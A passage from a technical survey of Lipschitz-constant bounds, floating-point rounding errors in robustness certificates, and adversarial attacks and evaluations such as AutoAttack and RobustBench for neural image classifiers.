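Storing the center in single precision moves each coordinate by about $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$, which puts the center outside the box, at a point where both units are on. Adding or subtracting $10^{-7}$ there has no effect because the sum rounds back to the same number, so the box shrinks to that one point. The gradient norm there is 0.0411, the value the three programs returned. This cannot fully explain CLEVER's result of 0.2816, which means that at least one of its samples was at a different point, where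 only the second unit was on.

When Zhou and colleagues increased the radius towards 1, the programs disagreed less, as one would expect if rounding caused the disagreement. In double precision, the original box would be more than 200 million steps wide, and Fast-Lip and ZLip would probably have found the steep pattern. LipMIP might still have missed it, because its solver, Gurobi, accepts solutions that violate constraints by a small tolerance. Even with more digits, the same rounding problem would occur in smaller boxes, whereas outward rounding removes it for boxes of every size.

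The wrong constant would have been harmless here. A certificate from this box cannot exceed $10^{-7}$, far less than any visible change to a picture. Starting from the crossing, the output never changes by more than 0.0411 times the change in the input, so a radius based on 0.0411 would have been correct there by luck. The experiment proves that the three programs are not validated, but it gives no reason to distrust their results on boxes of ordinary size.

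### A network for handwritten digits

Zhou and colleagues also tested a network trained on MNIST, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and two outputs, over a box of radius 0.001. lipDT returned 0.348153, and the values from LipMIP, ZLip and Fast-Lip were lower by only a few millionths of a percent. These differences are smaller than the gap between neighboring single-precision numbers of this size, so storing the correct answer in single precision could have caused them. A certificate based on these values would be wrong only in about its eighth digit.

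SeqLip's value was 93% too high. A global constant can be much larger than the local constant for such a small box, and if SeqLip again reported a Euclidean constant, the two values do not measure the same thing.

lipDT handled 784 inputs even though it cannot bisect a box even once with that many, so the first interval it computed must already have been narrow enough. That would happen if the box lay inside one linear piece of the network, where the gradient is constant. Fast-Lip is also exact in that case, which would explain why the sound methods agreed so closely. The test confirms that these methods work when few or no units are undecided, but it is too easy to rank them by accuracy.

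### The Lipschitz constant while a network overfits

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on only eleven data points and tracked $L$ from one epoch (one pass through the data) to the next. A network trained on so little data can overfit, matching the training points closely but behaving badly between them. The training points give only a lower bound on $L$. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and their target outputs differ by 0.5, a network that matches both must have a slope of at least 5 somewhere between them, but it may be much steeper. The training error doesn't measure this steepness, so $L$ must be calculated separately.

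CLEVER tracked the validated values well and was about 1% too low on average. At epoch 251, however, it returned about 127, while the validated value was 2.4456.

No gradient norm in the region exceeds $L$, so apart from rounding errors, every sampled value was at most 2.4456. The error must therefore have come from CLEVER's curve fitting, which overestimated the end point by a factor of 52.

Goodfellow's staircase made CLEVER's radius too large. Here the radius would be too small, which is safe but misleading. With a margin of 1, it would be about 0.008 instead of 0.41, and someone watching the training would conclude that the network had suddenly become fragile. Comparing the Lipschitz estimate with a guaranteed upper bound such as Fast-Lip's could catch an error like this if the bound is reasonably tight, but it would not catch an estimate that is too low.

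### Attacks on certified radii

Zhou and colleagues found their largest errors in a box chosen to be difficult. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) asked whether rounding also breaks certificates for ordinary models and inputs. Earlier attacks that exploited rounding, by Zombori and colleagues (2020) and Jia and Rinard (2021), had needed specially constructed networks or inputs.

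Their simplest target was a linear classifier with two classes, which decides by the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle + b$. Its certified radius for Euclidean changes is

$$r = \frac{|\langle w, x\rangle + b|}{\|w\|_2},$$

which is the usual margin divided by the gradient norm. Because the formula is exact for linear classifiers, there is no slack to absorb a rounding error. If the computed radius is even slightly too large, there may be a harmful input inside it.

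Standard attacks struggle to find that input, because it may lie inside the stated radius by a margin that appears only in the thirteenth decimal place. The number of candidates is also enormous, since a single coordinate can take about 131,000 double-precision values between 10 and $10 + 2^{-32}$ alone. Jin and colleagues therefore search in two stages. They first find the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, using the network's linear pieces if it is a ReLU network. They then move almost exactly the certified radius in that direction and randomly try many neighboring floating-point values, looking for one that changes the decision.

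Measuring the size of the change also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues counted successes using two tests. The weak test checked whether the norm, as ordinary software computes it, was within the certified radius. The strong test required a guaranteed upper bound on the norm to be within that radius. Under the weak test, the attack succeeded on more than 50% of inputs for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier trained on MNIST, and up to 15% for a neural network certified with a leading verifier. The rates were lower under the strong test but still above zero, although a valid certificate would have ruled out any success.

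The neural network result is more worrying because a verifier usually certifies less than the minimal perturbation, and this slack might be expected to protect it from small rounding errors. But when the verifier gave only a yes-or-no answer for a given radius, Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest radius worth attacking. A user who certifies a radius well below the distance to the decision boundary would be safer than these rates suggest.

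Subtracting a small safety allowance from every radius is not a reliable defense, because the rounding error depends on the number of inputs and operations. The errors that Jin and colleagues exploited ranged from $10^{-13}$ to $10^3$, and some attacks still succeeded after Jin and colleagues had reduced the radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which Zhou and colleagues had built into lipDT.

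Certifiers based on Lipschitz constants can fail more drastically, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an example in a program by Leino and colleagues. The example network has one input $x$ and two scores, $tx$ and $-tx$, where $t$ is a tiny positive weight. It picks the first class when $x$ is positive and the second when $x$ is negative. The score difference $2tx$ has slope $2t$, so the formula gives a radius of $|x|$, the exact distance to the boundary at zero. Because of rounding, the program returned $L = 0$, which makes every nonzero input appear robust against changes of any size, including those that move it across zero. The verified certifier gave a safe bound of $7.2761 \times 10^{-12}$ for the same network.

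### Rounding inside the network itself

lipDT encloses the errors in its own calculation of $L$, but the $L$ it computes belongs to an ideal network that works with exact real numbers. The network in actual use rounds too, and its decisions can differ from those of the ideal one.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that floating-point results depend on the number format and the order of the operations. A description of the network usually omits these details. In single precision, for example, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, because $10^8 + 1$ rounds to $10^8$, but $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Two computers that add a unit's inputs in different orders can therefore get different results for whether the unit is on, and a proof about the network as run on one computer need not hold on the other.

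Rounding can also remove properties that a certifier relies on. The SoftSign activation, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does. A certifier that evaluates an increasing activation only at the two ends of an interval to find its range could therefore miss values in between. For this reason, the same work tests whether general-purpose software verifiers can analyze the code that runs the network, after mixed results from earlier attempts.

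Certificates based on $L$ have a more basic problem because a network that runs in floating-point arithmetic is not a Lipschitz function, an objection Goodfellow raised against CLEVER in 2018. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* addresses this by applying the Lipschitz bound to the ideal network and separately bounding how far the floating-point network can deviate from it.

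A short calculation shows why this works. Suppose the computed score difference is never more than $e$ away from the exact one. If the computed margin is $m$, the exact margin is at least $m - e$. After a change of size $\epsilon$, the exact score difference is at least $m - e - L\epsilon$, and the computed one is at least

$$m - 2e - L\epsilon .$$

The running network's decision therefore stays the same for every change smaller than $(m - 2e)/L$. With $m = 2$, $L = 4$ and $e = 0.001$, the radius falls only from 0.5 to 0.4995. If the margin $m$ is at most $2e$, no radius can be certified.

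The hard part is proving a value of $e$ for the whole network. The 2026 work first derives conditions under which no number becomes too large for its format, because the standard bounds on rounding errors fail if one does. It then combines the errors of the network's parts into a bound on the total deviation. It presents the resulting check as the first Lipschitz-based one that is sound for floating-point execution. A radius from lipDT would need the same correction before it applied to the network as it runs in floating point.

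## Larger networks and other architectures, 2022 to 2026

Exact programs such as LipMIP and LipBaB handle networks with roughly a hundred hidden units, and the domain-theoretic method can bisect regions with about ten inputs. Researchers who wanted a guaranteed $L$ for larger networks therefore settled for an upper bound.

### Linear bounds on the backward pass

Shi and colleagues borrowed their technique from verifiers that bound a network's outputs. These verifiers enclose each ReLU between two straight lines, as Fast-Lin does, and substitute the lines layer by layer until they have bounded the output between two linear functions of the input. The largest value of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate.

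Backpropagation is also a calculation made of simple steps, so the same technique can bound the gradient. Shi and colleagues write it as a second graph attached to the network's own. If $J_{i+1}$ is the gradient with respect to the outputs of layer $i$, the next step back is

$$J_i = J_{i+1} D_i W_i ,$$

where $W_i$ holds the layer's weights and $D_i$ holds the slope of each unit. The slope is 0 for a unit that is always off, 1 for one that is always on, and anything in $[0,1]$ for an undecided one. These are Clarke's values, so the graph encloses the generalized Jacobian. Its last node computes the norm.

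Two operations in this graph need lines. One is the absolute value in the norm. The other is the product of a gradient entry $J$ and the slope $s$ of an undecided unit, because both can vary over the region. If $J$ lies between a negative $l$ and a positive $u$, then

$$\frac{-l}{u-l}\,(J-u) \ \le\ J s \ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(J-l).$$

Shi and colleagues prove that no other straight lines enclose this product more tightly. RecurJac is a looser special case because it uses the constants $l$ and $u$ as bounds instead, which discards the product's dependence on $J$.

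A small change to the network that served to explain RecurJac shows what the link is worth. Unit $a$ is undecided and has input weight 2, and unit $b$ is always on and has input weight $-1$. Let the always-on unit $A$ now receive $-a-b$, while the undecided unit $B$ still receives $2a+2b$. The slope of the output $A+B$ with respect to $a$ is the same as with respect to $b$. Call it $J$; it is $-1$ or 1, depending on $B$. RecurJac can't tell which state of $a$ is worst, so it bounds the two paths separately and gets $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$. With the lines, the product for $a$ is at most $\tfrac12(J+1)$, and the slope with respect to the input is at most

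$$2 \cdot \tfrac12 (J+1) - J = 1 .$$

The terms with $J$ cancel and the bound is exact.

For the two undecided units that contribute $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$, the lines give a bound of 5 and Fast-Lip gives 6, while the true value is 4. To close such gaps, Shi and colleagues add branch and bound. Their program takes the parts of the region with the loosest bounds, picks an undecided unit in each, and computes new bounds with the unit off and with it on. It picks the unit by estimating how much the split would help. In this example, one split gives a bound of 4 whether the unit is off or on. LipBaB, which uses intervals, needs a second split. As with LipMIP, the bound is valid even if the program stops early.

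### How tight the linear bounds are

The linear bounds came close to the exact Lipschitz constant on networks small enough for it to be computed. Shi and colleagues trained networks with 16 inputs and 32 units per hidden layer on artificial data and used boxes of radius 0.1. For the network of depth 4, LipMIP took 382 seconds to find the exact constant, 12.32. Branch and bound gave 12.36 in 16 seconds. At depth 8, LipMIP's upper bound was still 18,938 after 1,000 seconds. RecurJac gave 195, the layer product 181, and the linear bounds 36, which branch and bound lowered to 30.

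RecurJac did slightly better in one case, at depth 2, where it gave 15.45 and the linear bounds without splitting gave 16.00. The exact value was 15.42. The proof that RecurJac is never tighter assumes that both methods start from the same ranges for the units' inputs, and the two programs may have computed those ranges differently.

A local bound also loses its advantage if the region is too large. For a network with 64 units per layer, the linear bound rose from 15.5 at radius 0.01 to 40.3 at radius 0.2, which is above the 33.0 given by the layer product, a bound that holds everywhere.

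The next table gives average bounds for image classifiers over the first 100 test images. The bounds measure changes by their largest coordinate and were computed without branch and bound. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. Shi and colleagues had to reimplement RecurJac in their own program for the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, because the original could not handle those networks.

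| Network | Layer product | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Time for linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 3 layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 6 layers | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 4 layers | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
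| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 6 layers | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

A minute of branch and bound lowered the first value from 688 to 397 but the second only from 5,473 to 5,459. A convolutional network has so many undecided units that deciding a few barely changes the value.

The bounds are far below those of earlier methods, but most are still too large for a useful certificate. Each bound covers a single score, and the margin is the difference between two scores, so a certificate has to double the bound. With a margin of 10 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the bound of 397 certifies a change of about 0.013 to every pixel, or three of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The bound for the six-layer CIFAR-10 network certifies about a thousandth of one step. As with ZLip's generative models, the bounds may be large partly because the networks really are this steep.

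Shi and colleagues also used the sign of the gradient bounds to check whether a network's confidence always rises with a given feature. They trained the network to predict whether a person has a high income. Its confidence always rises with a feature if the interval for the corresponding gradient entry is positive over the feature's whole range. They proved this for weekly working hours in 98% of 100 test cases and for age in 40%, compared with 95% and 32% using RecurJac.

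### Slope limits in place of gradients

Linear bounds suit changes measured by the largest coordinate, but Shi and colleagues expect them to be much looser for Euclidean changes. Most methods with guarantees for Euclidean changes build on LipSDP.

LipSDP compares two inputs directly. For unit $k$, let $p_k$ be the difference between its inputs and $q_k$ the difference between its outputs. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, nor in the opposite direction, so $q_k$ lies between 0 and $p_k$. This is the same as

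$$q_k\,(p_k - q_k) \ge 0 .$$

Take a network with one hidden layer, where $\delta$ is the change in the input and $Vq$ the change in the output. Suppose we find nonnegative weights $\lambda_k$ such that

$$L^2\|\delta\|_2^2 - \|Vq\|_2^2 - 2\sum_k \lambda_k\, q_k\,(p_k - q_k) \ \ge\ 0$$

for every $\delta$ and $q$. For changes that really occur in the network, the sum is never negative, so $\|Vq\|_2 \le L\|\delta\|_2$ and $L$ is a valid Lipschitz bound. The left-hand side is quadratic, so checking it means checking that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming finds the weights that give the smallest $L$.

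For the zero network, $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$, this method gives $L = 1$, while the layer product is 2 and the true constant is 0. LipSDP can't give a tighter bound here because, like the chain rule for generalized gradients, it lets each unit have its own slope.

For other activations, the smallest slope $\alpha$ and the largest slope $\beta$ replace the limits 0 and 1, and the inequality becomes $(q_k - \alpha p_k)(\beta p_k - q_k) \ge 0$. The argument doesn't use the gradient of the whole network, so it doesn't require Clarke's chain rule or the mean value theorem.

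### One small problem per layer

The original LipSDP bounds the global Lipschitz constant and uses a single matrix that covers all the layers, which makes deep networks very slow to analyze. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) bounds local Lipschitz constants instead and replaces the single matrix with smaller ones.

It makes the bound local by giving every unit its own slope limits. Suppose a unit's input is 2 at the center of the ball and changes by at most 3 times the change in the network's input. In a ball of radius 0.5, the unit's input stays between 0.5 and 3.5. It is always positive, so both limits are 1. In a ball of radius 1, the range is $[-1, 5]$ and the limits are 0 and 1. The limits are the smallest and largest elements of the activation's Clarke generalized gradient over the unit's input range. The generalized gradient is used only for this step, on one activation at a time. Narrower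 limits never worsen the best bound from the full matrix.

The formula printed for tanh is wrong when the range contains zero, because it takes the largest slope from the end of the range nearer zero. For a range from $-1$ to 2 it gives 0.42, but the largest slope is 1, at zero. A program that used the formula as printed could return too small an $L$.

The method speeds up the calculation by working through the network one layer at a time, which is possible because each block of the large matrix involves only neighboring layers. It processes the first layer, records the effect in a smaller matrix, and passes that matrix to the next layer, much as one eliminates variables from a system of equations. The method also uses the smaller matrix to compute a Lipschitz bound for each unit in the next layer, and uses that bound to compute the unit's range and slope limits. Computing time therefore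 grows only in proportion to depth.

The method can lose accuracy when it chooses the weights $\lambda_k$, because it chooses each layer's weights based only on the next layer. Any weights that satisfy the inequality give a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes $L$ larger. Splitting the matrix does not itself reduce accuracy.

The method has three variants. The most accurate gives each unit its own weight and solves a small semidefinite program per layer. A faster one uses a single weight per layer, and the fastest replaces the solver with a formula. Solvers sometimes fail because of rounding, so the program checks each solution and falls back on a simpler variant if it fails the check. The check catches gross errors, but it isn't a validated computation in the sense of lipDT.

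*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* tests the method mostly on randomly generated networks with five inputs and two outputs, over a ball of radius 1. On networks of up to 25 layers, the most accurate variant gave bounds about as tight as LipSDP's or tighter. For 30 to 70 layers, LipSDP ran out of time unless it split the network into groups of ten layers and multiplied their Lipschitz constants. With 40 layers of 100 units, the local bound was more than $10^7$ times smaller than this product.

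That factor mostly reflects how uninformative a global bound can be for a deep random network. A better test of accuracy computed bounds over shrinking balls for a network with 30 layers of 128 units. The gradient at the center had length 0.0015, the minimum for any valid bound, and the layer product was $3.07 \times 10^{10}$. The bound from the most accurate variant dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25 and approached the gradient's length for the smallest balls. This is expected, because the method is exact once the ball lies inside one linear piece.

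The only trained networks in these experiments classify MNIST digits and have three hidden layers of 128 units. For one network trained with a penalty on its gradients, the local bounds gave certified radii on average 6.14 times as large as those from the layer product. The method does not yet cover convolutional or residual networks.

### Replacing ReLUs with linear functions

Undecided units cause most of the looseness in all these methods, so another approach is to reduce their number. Linearity grafting, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces some of a trained network's ReLUs with linear functions $\gamma z + \omega$ and then trains the network further. A linear unit has only one slope, so a program does not have to bound the slope.

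Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, choose which units to replace based on their likely effect on $L$. They multiply the width of a unit's input range by the size of its outgoing weights and prefer to replace units with a high product. They also add a training penalty that pushes the remaining units toward being always on or always off.

The table shows their results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. "Verified" is the share of images for which the network is correct and a verifier proves that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel alters the decision. "Withstood attack" is the share for which the network is correct and a strong attack fails.

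| Training | Local $L$ | Accuracy | Withstood attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 65.95 | 80.13% | 63.00% | 36.70% |
| Certified | 20.82 | 61.47% | 51.78% | 49.50% |
| Adversarial, with grafting and penalty | 16.63 | 71.09% | 56.44% | 52.00% |

Grafting lowered accuracy by nine percentage points and raised the verified share by fifteen, but the share that withstood the attack fell. Apart from small differences in the test images used, the true share of robust images lies between the last two columns, which is between 37% and 63% for the original network and between 52% and 56% for the grafted one. Grafting made the network much easier to verify, but these figures don't show whether the network also became more robust.

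Han and Kim state a lemma that grafting never increases the local Lipschitz constant as long as the new slopes are at most 1. The lemma can't be true of the exact constant. The network $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its constant is 1. Replacing both ReLUs with linear functions of slope 1 gives $x - (-x) = 2x$, whose constant is 2. An interval bound for the original network is already 2, because it allows both units to be active at once. The lemma is more plausible as a claim about computed bounds.

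Their rule for choosing units also mattered less than the grafting and further training as a whole. $L$ was 16.63 when they replaced the units with the highest scores and 17.49 when they replaced those with the lowest. On their MNIST network, the older selection rule and its own penalty gave much better verified accuracy, 95.3% against 81.8%.

These constants are hundreds of times smaller than the 18,638 that Shi and colleagues found for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. The comparison is rough because the networks also differ in other ways, but it suggests that training can affect the bound at least as much as the method of computing it.

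### Building networks with a known constant

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) argues for controlling the Lipschitz constant from the beginning. If no layer increases the distance between any two of its inputs, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, whatever its depth. The product of the layers' constants, which is nearly useless as a bound for an ordinary deep network, then becomes a good one. For Euclidean changes, the certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt 2$, and computing it takes a single run of the network.

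There are three ways to keep the layers from stretching distances. The simplest adds a training penalty that pulls each weight matrix toward an orthogonal one, which preserves all lengths. In practice this gives only approximately orthogonal matrices, so the limit of 1 isn't guaranteed. The second computes the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula whose result never stretches distances, such as $W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, this matrix is a rotation for any $\theta$. The third changes the training algorithm so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

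A network built this way can still have tiny certified radii if its margins are small. Training therefore has to reward large margins as well as correct answers, for instance by penalizing every image whose margin is below $\sqrt 2\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the desired radius. This can reduce accuracy. If two training images of different classes are less than $2\epsilon$ apart, no classifier can label both correctly and be robust at radius $\epsilon$ around each. Raising $\epsilon$ then makes training give up correct answers or radius on some images to gain radius on others. The limit on slopes also rules out functions that an ordinary network could use to fit the data.

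These designs also require extra computation, because training evaluates the formula for the weights at every step. After training, the program can store the result for most designs, but one popular convolutional design recomputes it for every input, and others need a Fourier transform and its inverse in each layer.

Ideally, a two-class network's score has a gradient of length exactly 1 around the decision boundary. The score near the boundary then equals the distance to it, so the certified radius equals the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation. Limiting the slope to at most 1 isn't enough, because the score may rise more slowly than the distance.

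### Equilibrium models

An equilibrium model has no fixed sequence of layers. Its hidden state $z$ is the solution of an equation such as

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wz + Ux + b),$$

in which the state appears on both sides. If $\|W\| < 1$, there is exactly one solution for every input. Comparing the solutions for two inputs shows that the state changes by at most $\|U\|/(1 - \|W\|)$ times the change in the input.

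This bound ignores the sign of the feedback. With one unit, $U = 1$, $b = 0$ and $W = -0.5$, the state for a positive input is $z = x/1.5$. The true constant is therefore 2/3, but the formula gives 2. The inequality behind LipSDP holds for any two solutions of the equation, with $p = Wq + U\delta$, and gives exactly 2/3 for this model.

Local bounds are harder to obtain for equilibrium models. LipBaB and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* work from the first layer to the last, using each layer's ranges to find the next layer's. In an equilibrium model, each unit's range can depend on every other unit's and on its own, so there is no first layer to start from. A local method has to start with a rough enclosure of the whole state and tighten it.

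### Attention layers

Attention layers, the central part of the transformers used for language, process a sequence of tokens. Each output is a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products between tokens. *Lipschitz Thinking* explains that, because of these products, an ordinary attention layer has no global Lipschitz constant.

Three tokens with one number each are enough to see this. Let their values be $0$, $t$ and $-t$, and let the first output be the average of the tokens with weights proportional to $e^{x_1 x_j}$. The slope of this output with respect to the first token is

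$$\frac{2t^2 + 1}{3},$$

which is 1 for $t = 1$, 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$. No single $L$ works for all inputs.

A local bound is still possible, because the tokens can't be arbitrarily large in a bounded region. The slope is the weight of the first token plus a covariance, and a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. If all tokens stay between $-10$ and $10$, the standard deviations are at most 20 and 10, so the slope is at most $1 + 20 \cdot 10 = 201$.

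Layer normalization, another common part of transformers, can prevent even a local bound. It divides a token's values by their spread, so its slope grows without limit as the spread approaches zero. If the region contains a token whose values are all equal, $L$ is finite only if the software adds a small constant to the denominator, as it usually does.

Some researchers have changed the attention layer to give it a global Lipschitz constant. One version replaces the products between tokens with squared distances, but its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer replaces every part of the transformer that lacks a Lipschitz constant. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, such designs are more useful for stabilizing training than for certification, and no known transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

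Shi and colleagues' graph could in principle include attention, but their experiments do not. Each product on the backward pass of a ReLU network has a factor between 0 and 1, whereas in attention both factors can range widely and the derivative multiplies several of them. Shi and colleagues considered using a linear relaxation from earlier work on verifying transformers, which handles products of two variable quantities, but found that it would be about as loose as RecurJac on their own problem.

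### The largest networks with a guaranteed local bound

The six-layer CIFAR-10 network of Shi and colleagues is the largest described here with a guaranteed local bound that covers changes to every pixel. Its published layer sizes imply about 94,000 hidden units and 4.7 million weights. The deepest is a random 70-layer network from *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, but it has only five inputs. Han and Kim also trained a network with 17 million parameters and used a verifier to certify its decisions on 51.4% of test images, but they did not report its local Lipschitz constant.

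ImageNet networks with tens of convolutional layers were still out of reach for Shi and colleagues in 2022.

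## What attacks show and what gradient bounds show

Most robustness figures for networks too large for a guaranteed gradient bound come from attacks. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, both unchanged and after any change within a stated distance. An attack can overestimate this share but not underestimate it, because every image it fails to get misclassified counts as robust, even if a harmful change exists.

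### Gradient attacks and masked gradients

In 2014, Goodfellow, who later criticized CLEVER, and two colleagues published the fast gradient sign method. It uses a single gradient and moves every pixel by the full allowed distance $\epsilon$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla \ell(x)).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which training minimizes. If the network has two classes and its score difference is linear, no other change of that size raises the loss more. In a nonlinear network, the direction given by the gradient at $x$ may stop raising the loss a short distance away. Projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues made the standard attack, therefore takes many smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and moves the image back into the ball whenever a step leaves it.

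By 2018 some new defenses seemed to withstand even these iterative attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. None of the nine came with a proof of its claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven worked by making the gradients useless to the attack. Some put an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding, in front of the network. Others added randomness, or ran such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded during backpropagation.

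Athalye and colleagues found a way around each obstacle. They replaced the derivative of a rounding step with that of the identity, a technique CLEVER's designers later borrowed. They averaged gradients over many random draws to deal with randomness, and rewrote the input in other variables so that the gradient could skip long computations. They defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. Four of the seven, when used on their own, were left with 0% accuracy. Adversarial training did not rely on masking, and a CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues had trained this way still classified 47% of images correctly when every pixel could change by up to 0.031.

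The same work lists five warning signs of masking:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds harmful inputs that the gradient attack missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack succeed more often.
- Even unlimited changes do not overturn every decision.

Other researchers began to treat a network that showed none of these signs as free of gradient obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defenses that inject random noise into the network. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, they objected that the signs do not cover every case, so their absence does not prove that a network is free of obfuscation.

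### A stronger search lowers the figure

A network's robustness figure can also be wrong because the search for adversarial examples was weak. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) used the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space. Within one region, finding the smallest change that alters the label is a convex problem, which can be solved efficiently. Solving it in every region would give the minimal adversarial perturbation exactly, but there are far too many regions. The researchers therefore started from an image with a different label from the original, picked random points near it, and solved the problem in the regions containing those points. Whenever this produced an adversarial image closer to the original, they continued the search from there.

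One of their targets was an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand limited changes to each pixel. The table gives its robust accuracy on the first 500 test images against changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 2.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepFool, a fast attack based on linear approximations | 91.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, one start | 81.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 64.4% |
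| Projected gradient descent, 10,000 starts | 53.6% |
| Search over linear pieces | 3.2% |

The network is the same in every row. An ordinary network with no defense scored 0.2% under the last attack, so the training had provided almost no protection against Euclidean changes of this size.

The new search over pieces was not always the strongest attack. On an MNIST network trained against Euclidean changes, projected gradient descent with 10,000 starts lowered robust accuracy at distance 2.5 to 36.6%, while the search lowered it only to 41.6%. The search was also slow, taking 150 hours on one graphics card for 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 55 hours for Carlini-Wagner and less than a minute for DeepFool.

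### AutoAttack and the public leaderboards

Many evaluations failed simply because the attacker chose poor settings. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced the failures of projected gradient descent partly to its fixed step size. Suppose a network that takes a single number misclassifies only values between 0.52 and 0.58, and its score slopes down toward that interval from both sides. An attack that starts at 0 with steps of 0.1 reaches 0.5, jumps to 0.6, and then alternates between the two forever. Croce and Hein's version halves the step when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. A step of 0.05 from 0.5 then lands on 0.55, which the network misclassifies.

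The usual loss can fail too. With two classes and a margin of $m$, its gradient is

$$-(1-p)\,\nabla g, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} .$$

For a margin of 2, the factor $1-p$ is about 0.12. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves every decision unchanged but raises the margin to 20. In single precision, $p$ then rounds to 1, so the gradient is exactly zero and the attack makes no progress. (A gradient bound is unaffected by this scaling, because the margin and $L$ both grow tenfold and the certified radius stays the same.) Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network on which the attack was ineffective for this reason, and dividing the scores by a constant made it work. They also designed a loss that divides one score difference by another, so the scale cancels.

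AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combined test, runs the improved gradient attack with each of the two losses. It adds FAB, which looks for the smallest input change that alters the classification, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradients. The test requires no tuning. On more than 50 networks from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 networks the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein recommend it as the minimum test for a new defense.

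The public leaderboard RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack and ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly, and 73.71% under changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. A network trained by the method of Madry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, slightly below the 47% reported in 2018, while an ordinary network had a robust accuracy of zero.

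Attacks adapted to a particular network have since lowered several AutoAttack figures:

| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on another network | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, network with a neural differential equation | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% |
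| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a trained network, would lead both lists if they were ranked by AutoAttack figures alone. The adapted attack treated the derivative of that operation much as Athalye and colleagues had treated rounding. RobustBench also excludes networks that use randomness or run an optimization loop on each input, because such defenses often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness, unless they come with provable guarantees.

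### Why a gradient bound gives no harmful input

The result of a successful attack is an image, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. How the attacker found it does not matter. A gradient bound that fails to certify a distance offers nothing comparable, because $L$ only limits how fast the score difference could fall. Take

$$g(x) = 2 - x + \text{ReLU}(x)$$

at the input $x = 0$. For positive $x$ the last two terms cancel and $g$ stays at 2. For negative $x$ the ReLU is off and $g$ rises above 2. No input changes the decision, yet the slope is $-1$ to the left of zero, so $L = 1$ on every ball around the input and the certified radius is 2. Nothing happens at distance 2. A program that also reported where the slope is steepest would name a negative input, where the network is surer of its decision than before.

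### Bounding the outputs directly

A verifier can avoid this loss by skipping the gradient and computing how low $g$ itself can go within the ball. If the lowest possible value is positive, the decision is safe. There are several ways to compute it, and they give different answers for the function above when $x$ ranges from $-r$ to $r$:

- Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. The term $-x$ is at least $-r$ and the ReLU is at least 0, so $g \ge 2 - r$. This certifies a radius of 2, the same as the gradient bound.
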